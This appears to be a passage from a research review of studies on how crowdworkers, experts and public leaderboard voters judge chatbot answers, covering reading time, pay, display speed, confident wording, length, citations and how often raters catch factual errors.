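Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams to estimate where people looked while talking to chatbots. Their final dataset covers 59 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Like Arena's voters, these workers wrote their own questions, but they were paid and had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation of three or more questions.

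Attention again fell mostly on the early part of the answers. People soon reached the end of short answers and went back over them, but they moved slowly through long ones and spent more of their time near the beginning. Some people read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and then turned back, and some barely read the answer at all. Of the readers in these studies, that last group is closest to the voter Surge describes, and it existed even among paid workers who had passed the study's quality checks.

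Chang and colleagues then tried to predict which of two answers a worker would prefer. Models that used only the text were right about 55% of the time. A model that also used mouse and gaze records was right 64% of the time, partly because people tend to read further into an answer they like. The number of words someone reads is therefore a poor measure of how carefully they are checking the answer.

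The study has little bearing on whether raters can judge truth. The researchers told workers to ask non-factual questions about subjects they had probably heard of but did not know well. They also chose capable models, whose answers usually contain no errors obvious to such readers. The study therefore cannot show whether attentive workers would have caught more mistakes than inattentive ones.

A laboratory study from the previous year, *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), used better equipment to record the eye movements of a smaller group, 24 people, as they read and rated pairs of answers. The researchers selected 360 prompts from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, and the two most contrasting answers to each. Participants saw and rated the answers one at a time, then chose between them. They read preferred and rejected answers in measurably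 different ways.

This study doesn't test accuracy either, and its participants all held at least a master's degree, unlike most raters. But Lopez-Cardona and colleagues let them skip up to 15 of the 45 prompts if they felt they lacked the background to judge the answers. Arena gives its voters a similar option. Researchers could use the same design to test whether people who can decline a question decline the ones they would get wrong, as Arena's defence of its voters depends on their doing.

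### Pay and hurry

Paid raters have a reason to hurry that voters lack. PreferRead's participants received a flat $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs. The ten pairs take about 20 minutes at a minute and a half each, plus time for the prompts, so with the tutorial the pay comes to less than $9 an hour. A participant who read half as much would have finished the pairs in half the time for the same money.

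Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) paid raters better and recorded how long they took. Their benchmark, *ProactBench*, tests whether chatbots anticipate needs that users imply but don't state. In one of its two human studies, Prolific workers received £17 for judging 17 answers, which the researchers expected to take an hour. Each worker read a conversation, the chatbot's answer and a set of grading criteria, then gave a mark with a short explanation. The median rating took 241 seconds. At that pace, all 17 take 68 minutes, slightly longer than expected, so the typical worker was not rushing.

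The second study was closer to leaderboard voting. Eight workers compared pairs of answers, one of which came from a model that had seen the criteria for anticipating the user's needs. They received £10 for 20 comparisons, which the researchers expected to take 35 minutes, or 105 seconds each. One worker took a median of 20 seconds per comparison, which included writing a one-sentence reason and recording a confidence score, so the reading must have taken less. At that speed, the job takes about seven minutes and pays roughly £90 an hour instead of £17.

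Harfi and colleagues screened their workers, all of whom had a degree, a Prolific qualification for AI tasks, and at least 100 earlier submissions with an approval rate of 95% or more. Eight workers are too few to estimate how common very fast raters are among paid raters generally, but the one in this sample shows that screening by past record can let such raters through.

### Filtering out fast ratings

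Before collecting any ratings, Harfi and colleagues decided to repeat the analysis without anyone whose median time fell below 60 seconds, because they thought a careful comparison of two paragraphs would take longer than that. In their main analysis, which included everyone, raters preferred the answer written with the criteria in 79.9% of the 144 comparisons that did not end in a tie. Without the fast worker, the figure was 89.5%.

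This worker seems to have consistently preferred one kind of answer rather than clicked at random. She chose the answer written with the criteria in only 4 of 20 comparisons, and random clicking would produce a result that low less than 1% of the time. The answers written with the criteria contained extra suggestions, so they were probably longer. If so, this very fast rater didn't fit Surge's picture of people who click on whatever is longest. A single worker proves little, but a filter that removes her also removes a point of view, which makes the remaining raters look more unanimous.

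Arena's researchers had a similar aim. Chi and colleagues list the 60-second minimum for website votes among the steps they took to ensure high-quality data, along with removing ties and websites that failed to build. They therefore regard very quick votes on websites as less useful for studying preferences, though the public leaderboard may still count them.

A minimum time is easy to apply but doesn't show whether raters checked the answer. It excludes specialists who recognise a mistake at once, and it removes easy choices along with careless ones, as the theory of response times predicts. It also keeps raters who leave the page open without reading. Where the answers are long, 60 seconds is too short to read them in full, since an average reader covers only 238 words in that time.

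In a small side experiment, Chang and colleagues had workers compare the factual accuracy of answers a weaker model gave to 30 questions. For each answer, workers had to pick a specific claim, search the internet for it, and paste in a statement from a page they found as evidence. The researchers required this because the model's errors were hard to spot at first glance. Each comparison took around ten minutes and paid $1.60 or $2.

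Even so, the two workers who judged each comparison agreed only weakly about factual accuracy. The correlation between their scores was 0.33 in one set of comparisons and 0.15 in the other, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of the disagreement may have come from workers checking different claims, since the same answer can contain both true and false ones. Checking every claim would have taken much longer than ten minutes.

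## Experiments that change the presentation of an answer

The studies of reading only observed raters, but in 2026 the French government's chatbot arena showed visitors the same answers in two ways, partly by accident.

### The same words, written out or shown at once

The French Ministry of Culture runs compar:IA, a site that, like LMArena, shows two anonymous answers side by side and invites users to vote. Chatbots normally stream their answers, displaying the text as they produce it. In March 2026, the site began storing recent answers to opening prompts to save money. If the same model had recently answered the same prompt, the software randomly chose whether to request a fresh answer or replay a stored one. The programmers meant replays to appear gradually, like fresh answers, but a bug shortened the pauses between pieces of text. The median replay filled its side of the screen in 0.3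 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for the median fresh answer.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, treated this draw as an experiment. They used 1,005 votes that picked a winner, from conversations in which at least one answer could have come from the store. Among answers to the same prompt, appearing at once cut an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.4. Replays won only 22% of the time against fresh answers.

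Fresh and stored answers might have differed in wording, though on average the stored ones were only about 1% longer. Chen and colleagues also found 265 stored texts that had received decisive votes in both forms. On average, the same text won 57% of its votes when the site wrote it out and 29% when it appeared at once, a drop of about 1.2 points on the Bradley–Terry scale.

Voters could also attach tags to explain their choice. When the same text appeared at once, they were 7 points more likely to call it incorrect, 12 points more likely to call it superficial, and 23 points less likely to call it complete, relative to the answer beside it. The site's designers had expected the opposite because they thought fast answers might seem more fluent or reliable.

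Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. People may give credit for effort they can see, as earlier research found when travel websites displayed their searches in progress. Or people may find text easier to follow when it unfolds at a readable pace, and skim a block that arrives all at once. The second explanation would tie the result to how closely voters read, but the data can't distinguish between the two. Part of the penalty comes from the contrast with an answer still appearing on the other side, since a replay drew 3.0 points fewer thumbs-up reactions than usual beside a fresh answer but 1.4 points fewer beside another replay.

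Chen and colleagues also studied 80,205 decisive votes between two streamed answers, some of which arrived slowly because the model's provider was busy. Voters showed no detectable preference for answers that took longer than usual for their length.

### How far the replay result reaches

The draw applied only to prompts that several people had typed, and ten prompts account for 62% of the eligible answers. Many of the prompts were short questions, such as the capital of France. If both answers give Paris, a voter has little besides delivery to compare, so delivery may decide more votes than it would on a hard question. However, the penalty also appeared with long answers. It was 48 points where the two answers averaged over 1,500 characters and 19 points where they averaged under 300. The estimate for short answers is imprecise, and a direct test found no reliable trend with length.

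The comparison of identical texts did not rely on the draw either. Every stored text first appeared as a fresh answer, typically about an hour before its replay, and Chen and colleagues could use only texts that received votes in both forms. For 44 of the texts, they could restrict the comparison to appearances that had been subject to the draw, and the gap was again about 28 points. The study is a preprint, so other researchers still need to examine its method, which uses public logs to reconstruct which answers the site could have replayed.

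The tags are weaker evidence than the votes. They were optional, and voters chose them along with the vote, so someone who already disliked an answer may have ticked "incorrect" to justify the vote. So the 7-point rise doesn't show that anyone doubted a particular claim.

Most visitors also never voted. Across all eligible answers, including those in conversations that ended in a tie or without a vote, appearing at once lowered the win rate by 1.5 percentage points, from 11.2%, and raised the loss rate by 2.3 points, from 11.0%.

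A random draw of this kind may do little damage to training. A reward model's input includes the text of an answer but not how it was displayed, so the same text would sometimes win and sometimes lose, which is random error. A ranking is more vulnerable, because if a site replayed one model's answers more often than another's, that model would fall in the ranking for a reason unrelated to the content of its answers.

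### Confident wording

Tone is harder to isolate than delivery, because an answer can't sound surer without different words. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied tone with instructions that raters did not see. The researchers asked five models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to sound cautious and unsure. The raters, who were crowdworkers, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers also labelled 300 of the answers themselves, because tone might change how many errors the models made. The table leaves out refusals.

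| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | The researchers found one in | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The researchers found errors about twice as often in the authoritative answers as in the unsure ones. The crowdworkers found them less than a third as often, so their marks ranked the two tones in the wrong order. Even if every error they marked was real, they missed roughly nine in ten of those in the authoritative answers. (An individual worker may have done better, since the published rates pool several people's marks and an error that only one of them noticed could drop out.)

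These workers were told to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and Hosking and colleagues report median pay of over £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. That is far more than two seconds, but it leaves little time for searching.

The experiment's 300 answers were split among five versions of the instructions, about 60 for each, so the researchers' rates for the two tones differ by only about eight erroneous answers. The people who labelled the answers also had a hypothesis about the result and acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. The instruction to sound unsure made answers shorter, with fewer claims, and the remaining errors may have been easier to spot.

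Other groups of crowdworkers rated how assertive the answers were and how good they were overall. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.68, which led Hosking and colleagues to worry that training on such scores would make models more assertive. They point out that the correlation doesn't show which causes which. This is harder to settle because the question asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and people may find an answer persuasive because it is good. The instructions give better evidence of cause, since answers written to sound authoritative scored slightly higher for quality than ordinary ones, and those written to sound unsure scored lowest.

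Long words and technical terms did not have the same effect, and hardly changed how often the crowdworkers reported factual errors.

### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used exam and trivia questions with known answers, so they didn't have to label the answers themselves. In their main experiment, 179 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and estimated the probability that it was correct. Each answer was phrased as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. Each question appeared about equally often in each of the nine combinations of confidence and length.

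People gave answers a higher probability of being right when the model sounded surer, which confirms the earlier finding about tone with a more direct measure of belief. They also gave higher probabilities to answers with long explanations than to those with short ones, and the lowest to answers with none. The longer explanations raised confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones, and did not help people tell them apart. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by how often a person gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one, where guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

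Tone can still carry useful information. A language model assigns internal probabilities to possible answers, and in this study those probabilities separated right from wrong answers considerably better than people did, with scores of 0.75 to 0.78. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people distinguished right from wrong answers better than they had with the models' default explanations. Confident wording misleads when it is unrelated to accuracy, and the correlation ρ in the earlier model of style and training represents that relationship.

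The participants mostly had no knowledge of their own to check the answers against. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they disagreed, they were right less often than the model was. They were more like users asking about an unfamiliar subject than specialists testing a chatbot on their own field. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers on it, although the study had few experts.

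### Length in real votes

Steyvers and colleagues assigned length at random, which nobody does on a public arena. Chen and colleagues estimate that an answer about 2.7 times as long wins 13.9 points more often, or a little under 10 points for each doubling. This estimate comes from a statistical adjustment in their study of slow answers, not from the replay draw, and a longer answer may win because it says more.

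Votes by researchers suggest that content can account for much of the effect of length. Longer answers also tend to win on SciArena, a site where researchers compare answers to scientific questions. *SciArena* (2025) reports a coefficient of 0.14 for length, compared with 0.25 on Arena's original text leaderboard and 0.33 on its leaderboard for chatbots that search the web. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena. Length made no detectable difference once they accounted for which model wrote each answer, what it cited, and how much unique content it had, meaning content that the other answer lacked. An answer with one standard deviation more unique content won 4.2 points more often.

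This shows that the apparent effect of length depends on what else an analyst accounts for, but not that ordinary voters reward only content. Arena's style control has the same problem. Random assignment avoids it, but Steyvers and colleagues' long explanations contained extra reasoning as well as extra words. Padding an answer without adding any content would come closer to isolating the effect of length itself.

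### Citations

Citations are easier to vary, because an experimenter can add or remove them without changing the text. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, did this with 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024. They used the answers Google's AI search feature gave to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One group of 814 people saw the answers without references, and another group of 785 saw the same text with clickable references. Everyone rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and Li and Aral combined the five ratings into a measure of trust.

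References increased trust and made people more willing to share the answer. For each answer in the group with references, the software also randomly decided whether to replace one reference with a broken, irrelevant or invented one. The replacement had no detectable effect on trust.

The test of bad references was mild. It changed one reference in each of seven answers and left the other two answers alone because Google's references there were already hallucinated. A reader would usually have had to click on the right link to notice. The result shows that people trust an answer more when it has references, even if they haven't checked them. They might well lose that trust after finding a fake. References significantly increased trust on only three of the nine questions, which were about inflation policy, jobs lost to AI, and civilian oversight of the police. The effect was larger among people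 without a college degree.

Li and Aral showed another group the same answers with coloured highlighting. Orange marked statements for which a search had found conflicting or no relevant sources, and green marked statements with supporting ones. Trust fell, even when an answer contained both colours. This is compatible with the finding that expressions of uncertainty can help people, because a warning can lower trust overall and still improve judgement. Li and Aral measured average trust, not whether trust fell more for the statements that deserved less of it. A developer who looks only at ratings would see the drop and might remove the warning.

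Voters on public sites seem to treat citations much as the participants in this experiment did. *Search Arena* (2025) examined votes on chatbots that search the web. Citations that supported the claim next to them and citations that were irrelevant to it were associated with winning to nearly the same degree (0.29 and 0.27 on the Bradley–Terry scale). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found no significant preference for higher-quality outlets when both chatbots cited news outlets.

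*SciArena* reports that researchers who vote on scientific answers, by contrast, clearly prefer citations that match the claims beside them. Hou and colleagues found that an answer with one standard deviation more citations won 3.5 points less often, while one that drew on a wider mix of sources won 1.8 points more often. In a second set of 169 comparisons by annotators with PhD-level training, answers did worse if their citations did not match their own reference lists. These voters knew the field and had access to the cited sources. Nobody assigned expertise or access at random, so we can't tell from the votes whether expertise, access or the questions themselves explain why these voters behaved differently.

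### Liking an answer and believing it

A developer could reply that style is part of quality. Headings save readers time, explanations give them something to check, and references help them know where to look. Someone who votes for an answer because it is pleasant to read isn't making a mistake, particularly on a site where voters are asked which answer suits them better. The 25.8-point penalty on compar:IA fits this view, since voters may just have enjoyed one experience more than the other.

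The reply doesn't cover cases in which the same features change what people take to be true. Steyvers and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of such cases, because their participants estimated only how likely an answer was to be correct and had no reason to give a higher number to one they merely enjoyed reading. Hosking and colleagues also separated the two judgements by asking different people to mark errors and to score overall quality. Li and Aral's measure combines accuracy with completeness, and references could make an answer seem more complete without making its claims more believable. On compar:IA, only the optional tags concern truth. Chen and colleagues suggest asking readers how likely a specific, checkable claim is to be correct before they give any overall opinion.

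When people are asked separately whether an answer is true, their overall opinion of the answer may still affect their judgement. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch made these answers irrelevant but didn't affect their factual accuracy, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked these answers as factually wrong more often. They seem to have decided that the answer was bad and then assumed that it contained errors. The "incorrect" tags on compar:IA could have arisen in the same way.

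Checking for errors can in turn influence the overall score. Some of Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers went through the list of possible errors before giving an overall score, and others gave only the score. For almost every kind of error, the first group's scores were more closely related to the errors. A site that asked voters about mistakes before asking for their favourite answer might therefore collect votes that depend more on accuracy, although voters would still have to notice the mistakes.

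## Experiments on whether raters catch factual errors

To measure how often raters catch errors, researchers have to know which answers are wrong before anyone rates them. Some plant the errors themselves, while others use questions with known answers or claims already known to be true or false. Researchers can also test whether giving raters more time, knowledge or evidence helps them catch more errors.

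### Planted errors in everyday answers

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 everyday questions in twelve ways. Some answers were correct, and others contained one minor error, about three minor errors or about three major ones. Others had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each version was written at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50, and the researchers edited any answer that lacked the requested errors. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. Major errors were much easier to spot. For example, one answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

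The raters were 377 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk with long and nearly perfect records on the site. They saw two answers side by side and had to wait 20 seconds before choosing. A second group of 20 people, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged 200 of the pairs and spent about two minutes on each. Their expertise was in English, since each held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. The questions needed no specialist knowledge.

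Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the version of the Bradley–Terry score used in chess. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being chosen.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| Long, one minor error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Long, several minor errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Long, several major errors | 1025 | 892 |
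| Short, correct | 970 | 1029 |

According to these ratings, crowdworkers prefer a long correct answer to a long one with several major errors 59% of the time, and experts do so 83% of the time. GPT-4 wrote both answers at the same length, so a rater who missed the errors had little reason to prefer either. If those raters split evenly, crowdworkers caught the errors about 19% of the time and experts about 65%. A rater who noticed an error but still chose that answer counts here as having missed it.

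The crowdworkers were not clicking at random, since their ratings imply that a long correct answer beats a short correct one 67% of the time, almost the same as the experts' 68%. The two groups differed much more over errors. Crowdworkers even rated long answers with several major errors above short correct ones, which implies that the wrong answer wins 58% of the time. Given a catch rate of 19%, about 71% of the workers who missed the errors must have chosen the longer answer. In the earlier model, which compares a polished wrong answer with a plain correct one, raters with that preference need a catch rate of nearly 30% for the two answers to tie.

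The experts preferred the short correct answer in that comparison, but they rated a long answer with one minor error well above a short correct one. The second preference can be sensible if the error is an invented name in otherwise good advice. A reward model trained on such choices would still learn to penalize invented names only slightly.

Wu and Aji then asked raters to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. For accuracy, crowdworkers rated short answers with several major errors at 955 and short correct answers at 963. Asking about accuracy separately did little to help raters who hadn't noticed the errors, although Hosking and colleagues' results had made this look promising.

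GPT-4 also rated the answers as an LLM judge. It put a wider gap than the experts did between the long correct answers and those with major errors, though it had largely written the text it was judging. It also rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, and marked answers down more for bad grammar than for major factual errors.

### Programmers who could run the code

Wu and Aji's raters had no particular reason to look anything up. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave their raters better means of checking. The researchers put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another, to the free version of ChatGPT, which was then based on GPT-3.5. They compared its answers with accepted human answers and other sources, and found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information.

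Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, judged ChatGPT's answers alongside human ones. There were eight questions, and ChatGPT was wrong on five. Each programmer had 20 minutes and got through about five questions on average, which left roughly four minutes for each pair of answers. They could search the web, read documentation and run code, but they could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. All of them tested at least some of the code.

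The twelve programmers failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so if the programmers had ignored correctness, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they chose would have been wrong. They did no better than that, although ten of the twelve named correctness as their main reason for preferring an answer. The sample of 56 pairs is too small to show that they did worse, and some questions may have come up more often than others, which could change the 63% figure.

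Participants missed errors most often when checking required setting up a program or reading long documentation. Seven participants said ChatGPT's thorough, logical explanations misled them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missed errors, but with twelve participants they could have detected only a very strong link.

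The participants also correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT 81% of the time. That may have made them more suspicious of that answer than Arena's voters would be, who know that both answers come from chatbots.

### Newer models

Both experiments used models from 2023. Later models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, so raters might now catch a larger or smaller share of errors than they did in these experiments.

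In *VArsity* (2025), 30 engineering students looked for three errors in a solution by o1, an OpenAI model designed to reason through problems. Eleven students found all three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. Together they caught 50 of a possible 90 errors, or 56%. Unlike leaderboard voters, these students knew they were looking for errors. One student solved the problem before looking at o1's work, got the same wrong answer, and then didn't know how to proceed.

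*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a similar figure for medical trainees, who detected AI hallucinations, or invented content, with 55% accuracy overall and 44% in complex clinical cases. Students in its own study mostly mentioned false citations and fabricated facts. It points out that anyone can look up a reference, but spotting flawed reasoning requires knowledge of the field.

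*Is That Clear?* (2026) planted flaws in chatbot responses and recorded how people reacted. These flaws may differ from the factual errors in the other studies. Participants reported noticing the specific problem in 50% of the flawed responses when the chatbot had asked no clarifying question and in 40% when it had, a difference that could be due to chance. They agreed with the faulty paragraph 24% of the time when they noticed the flaw, compared with 92% when they did not.

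Participants who only suspected that something was wrong agreed with the paragraph 90% of the time, almost as often as those who noticed nothing. General warnings about a model's typical errors, which Lang and colleagues' theory supports, may therefore change few of the raters' choices unless raters can also find the error.

Raters also report errors that don't exist. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task marked errors in generated text. The researchers reviewed 108 of these marks and judged only 45% correct. When raters compare answers for training, a false alarm can lead them to reject the correct one. Asking raters to be stricter may therefore help them catch more errors without making their choices more accurate.

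Annotators can miss errors even when they have the source document. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that annotators in an earlier project had labelled consistent with their sources. A language model suggested possible errors, and the researchers judged each suggestion themselves. They found inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries (26%).

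### A few more seconds

If raters miss errors because they hurry, slowing them down should help. The clearest tests of this used news headlines. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) asked people whether headlines from social media accurately described real events. Participants first had to answer within seven seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, which left little attention for thinking. They then saw the headline again and could take as long as they liked to answer.

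Participants first judged headlines under a deadline while doing a memory task. After reconsidering, they believed fewer false headlines, while their belief in true ones hardly changed. This held whether or not a headline suited their politics. A separate group, who answered only once and without any limit, also judged headlines better than the hurried group. Because the first answers combined a deadline with a memory task, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from time alone.

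Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, tested time pressure without the memory task. They gave 378 people six seconds to judge each headline and 382 people unlimited time, and paid everyone a small bonus for each correct judgement. People with six seconds were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those with no limit. Time pressure made people worse at recognising both true and false headlines.

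The three-point difference is small partly because the deadline was mild. In a pilot without a limit, half of the responses took less than 6.9 seconds, so the six-second limit was close to the time people would have taken anyway. A two-second limit might have done more harm. By Brysbaert's estimate of average reading speed, people can read about 24 words in six seconds, which is enough for most headlines but less than a tenth of each 272-word pair in PreferRead.

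A headline usually makes one claim, which the reader can see all at once. The headlines in Sultan and colleagues' experiment also came with a picture and the name of a source. A chatbot answer may contain dozens of claims, with the false one near the end and no publisher to help the reader judge it. Haste probably causes more mistakes with chatbot answers than with headlines, because a hurried voter may never reach the error.

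Even once a voter has reached an error, extra time may also help less than it does with headlines. Thinking longer helps people reject a headline that clashes with what they know, but a reader may know nothing that contradicts a wrong date or dose in a chatbot answer. Readers are also less wary of chatbots than of headlines. Sultan and colleagues' participants tended to call headlines false, whereas Steyvers and colleagues' participants mostly agreed with the model's answers.

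### Evidence and explanations

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues tested whether raters judge claims better when they have something to check them against. Crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool other people, and half of the claims were true. Eighty people from Prolific each judged 20 claims. One group saw only the claims and was right 59% of the time. Another group also received ten related Wikipedia passages and was right 73% of the time, taking about two and a half minutes per claim. A third group read a short explanation by GPT-3.5 of why the claim was true or false, and was right 74% of the time, taking about a minute per claim.

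The explanations look like a bargain until they are wrong, which happened for 22% of the claims.

| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy where GPT-3.5's explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The explanation and the passages | 87% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

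The people in the first two rows and the last row did not see the explanation that the column headings refer to, so their results show how hard the same claims were without it. On claims where GPT-3.5 was wrong, reading its explanation lowered people's accuracy from about chance to well below chance. People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. When they rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself, so a consistent one would presumably have fooled more of them.

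People who read GPT-3.5's explanations would have done better by always agreeing with them. The readers judged 74% of the claims correctly, compared with 78% for GPT-3.5, because they rejected more right explanations than wrong ones. Most people who rejected a right explanation relied on a guess or on something they believed they knew. One judged a false claim about Alcatraz to be true because of what they remembered from a tour of the prison.

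*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found a similar trade-off when people searched for information with a chatbot. Those who trusted chatbots more gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was right and less accurate ones when it was wrong. Training raters to be more sceptical could therefore make them better at judging wrong answers but worse at judging right ones.

A chatbot answer resembles Si and colleagues' explanations more than their passages, because it both makes a claim and argues for it. The version with arguments for both sides is closest to an Arena vote in which two chatbots disagree. People in that group mostly chose the side that seemed more convincing. They did much better than people who saw only GPT-3.5's single explanation when that explanation was wrong, but worse when it was right. Combining the two figures in the table gives an overall accuracy of roughly 69%, which is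 better than with no help but no better than with the passages. Disagreement between two answers can alert a voter to a problem, but the voter still has to work out which answer is wrong.

Across all the groups, the correlation between how long people took and how often they were right was only 0.10. Adding the explanation to the passages increased the time to 2.7 minutes but didn't significantly improve accuracy. Access to Wikipedia helped more than slower reading, but even with the passages people misjudged about a quarter of the claims. In nearly a fifth of cases, the passages lacked some of the evidence needed to judge the claim.

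### When quick judgements add up

The results so far are discouraging for individual raters, but a group can be accurate even when its members often aren't. Allen, Arechar and colleagues showed this in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), using 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. 1,128 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated the accuracy of 20 articles each after reading only the headline and lead sentence. They averaged 36 seconds per rating.

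The fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. The average rating of eight laypeople who saw the publisher's name had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, and with 22 laypeople it reached 0.66. This comparison slightly favors the laypeople, because an average of three fact-checkers is steadier than any one fact-checker's ratings. With a single fact-checker, the correlation for 22 laypeople would be about 0.57, still close to the 0.62 among fact-checkers.

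A crowd of 26 would rate a true article above one that was false, misleading or unclear 86% of the time, and at least 90% of the time for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed. Allen and colleagues estimate that ten ratings, enough for good results, cost about 90 cents per article. Surge therefore overstates its case when it argues that people who judge quickly and check nothing can't produce a useful signal about truth.

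Allen and colleagues warn that individual participants often misjudged headlines, and their method needs several ratings of each article. On Arena, voters mostly write their own prompts, so a particular pair of answers usually gets one vote, which is a poor guide to that pair. But a leaderboard combines many votes on each chatbot, and a reward model learns from many similar answers, so both can average out random errors without repeated votes on the same pair.

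Shared bias is a bigger obstacle. Allen and colleagues formed crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, whose political biases tend to cancel out. No comparable group of raters prefers short, hesitant answers to balance those who like long, confident ones. When all the answers were long, combined ratings from Wu and Aji's crowdworkers ranked them correctly, from correct down to several major errors, although the top two were close enough for chance to explain their order. When the wrong answer was longer than the right one, the same crowd got the order wrong. As the earlier calculation of majority votes showed, adding more raters of this kind would only make the wrong result more certain.

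X (formerly Twitter) tries to guard against shared bias in its Community Notes system, which attaches a user's fact-check to a post only when a diverse group of users agrees that the note is helpful (*Trust the crowd*). A leaderboard could copy this only if it could identify voters whose tastes in presentation differ.

Allen and colleagues also gave their raters a different task from that of Arena's voters. They asked raters directly about accuracy, in seven ways, and averaged the answers. They assigned articles to each rater at random and used only articles with a factual claim in the headline or lead sentence, so raters always saw one. Arena's voters choose their own subjects and say which answer they prefer, and the most important claims may appear anywhere in the answers.

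A single vote on a fluent answer meets almost none of these conditions. A developer could recreate them by taking individual claims out of the answers, removing the formatting, and asking a varied group whether each claim is true. Even then, the group can only combine what its members know. It may well include someone who knows enough to doubt an implausible political headline, but there could be no one in it who can judge a claim about an obscure drug.

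In Allen and colleagues' data, using only raters with above-average political knowledge roughly halved the number needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. With 26 raters, however, selecting for knowledge no longer helped significantly. Arena's defence depends most on specialists judging answers to questions from their own work, and none of these experiments tested them.

The table compares the main experiments. Its percentages measure different things, so a higher number in one row doesn't mean those raters were better.

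| Study | Raters | Time | Tools or evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Aji | 377 crowdworkers | At least 20 seconds a pair | None supplied | Caught about 19% of answers with several major errors (estimated from ratings) |
| Wu and Aji | 20 graduates | About 2 minutes a pair | None supplied | Caught about 65% of the same kind (estimated from ratings) |
| Kabir and colleagues | 12 programmers | About 4 minutes a pair | Web search, documentation, running code | Caught 61% of wrong answers |
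| Bago and colleagues | 1,012 crowdworkers | 7 seconds, then no limit | None supplied | Believed fewer false headlines after reconsidering |
| Sultan and colleagues | 760 online participants | 6 seconds or no limit | None supplied | Judged 69.6% of headlines correctly with the limit, 72.7% without |
| Si and colleagues | 16 crowdworkers | No limit | None supplied | Judged 59% of claims correctly |
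| Si and colleagues | 16 crowdworkers | No limit; took 2.5 minutes a claim | Wikipedia passages | Judged 73% of claims correctly |
| Si and colleagues | 16 crowdworkers | No limit; took 1 minute a claim | GPT-3.5's explanation | Judged 74% of claims correctly, but 35% where the explanation was wrong |
| Allen and colleagues | Crowds of 26 laypeople | About 36 seconds a rating | Publisher's name | Rated a true article above an untrue or unclear one 86% of the time |

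## Public leaderboard votes compared with fact checks

The experiments on catching errors used recruited raters and prepared questions. The most direct test of Surge's claim is to rejudge answers that real users have voted on, preferably after checking the facts. The researchers who built the leaderboard site did this in 2024, and Surge did it in 2025. In 2026 Arena used software to check more than two million claims.

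### Experts who checked before choosing

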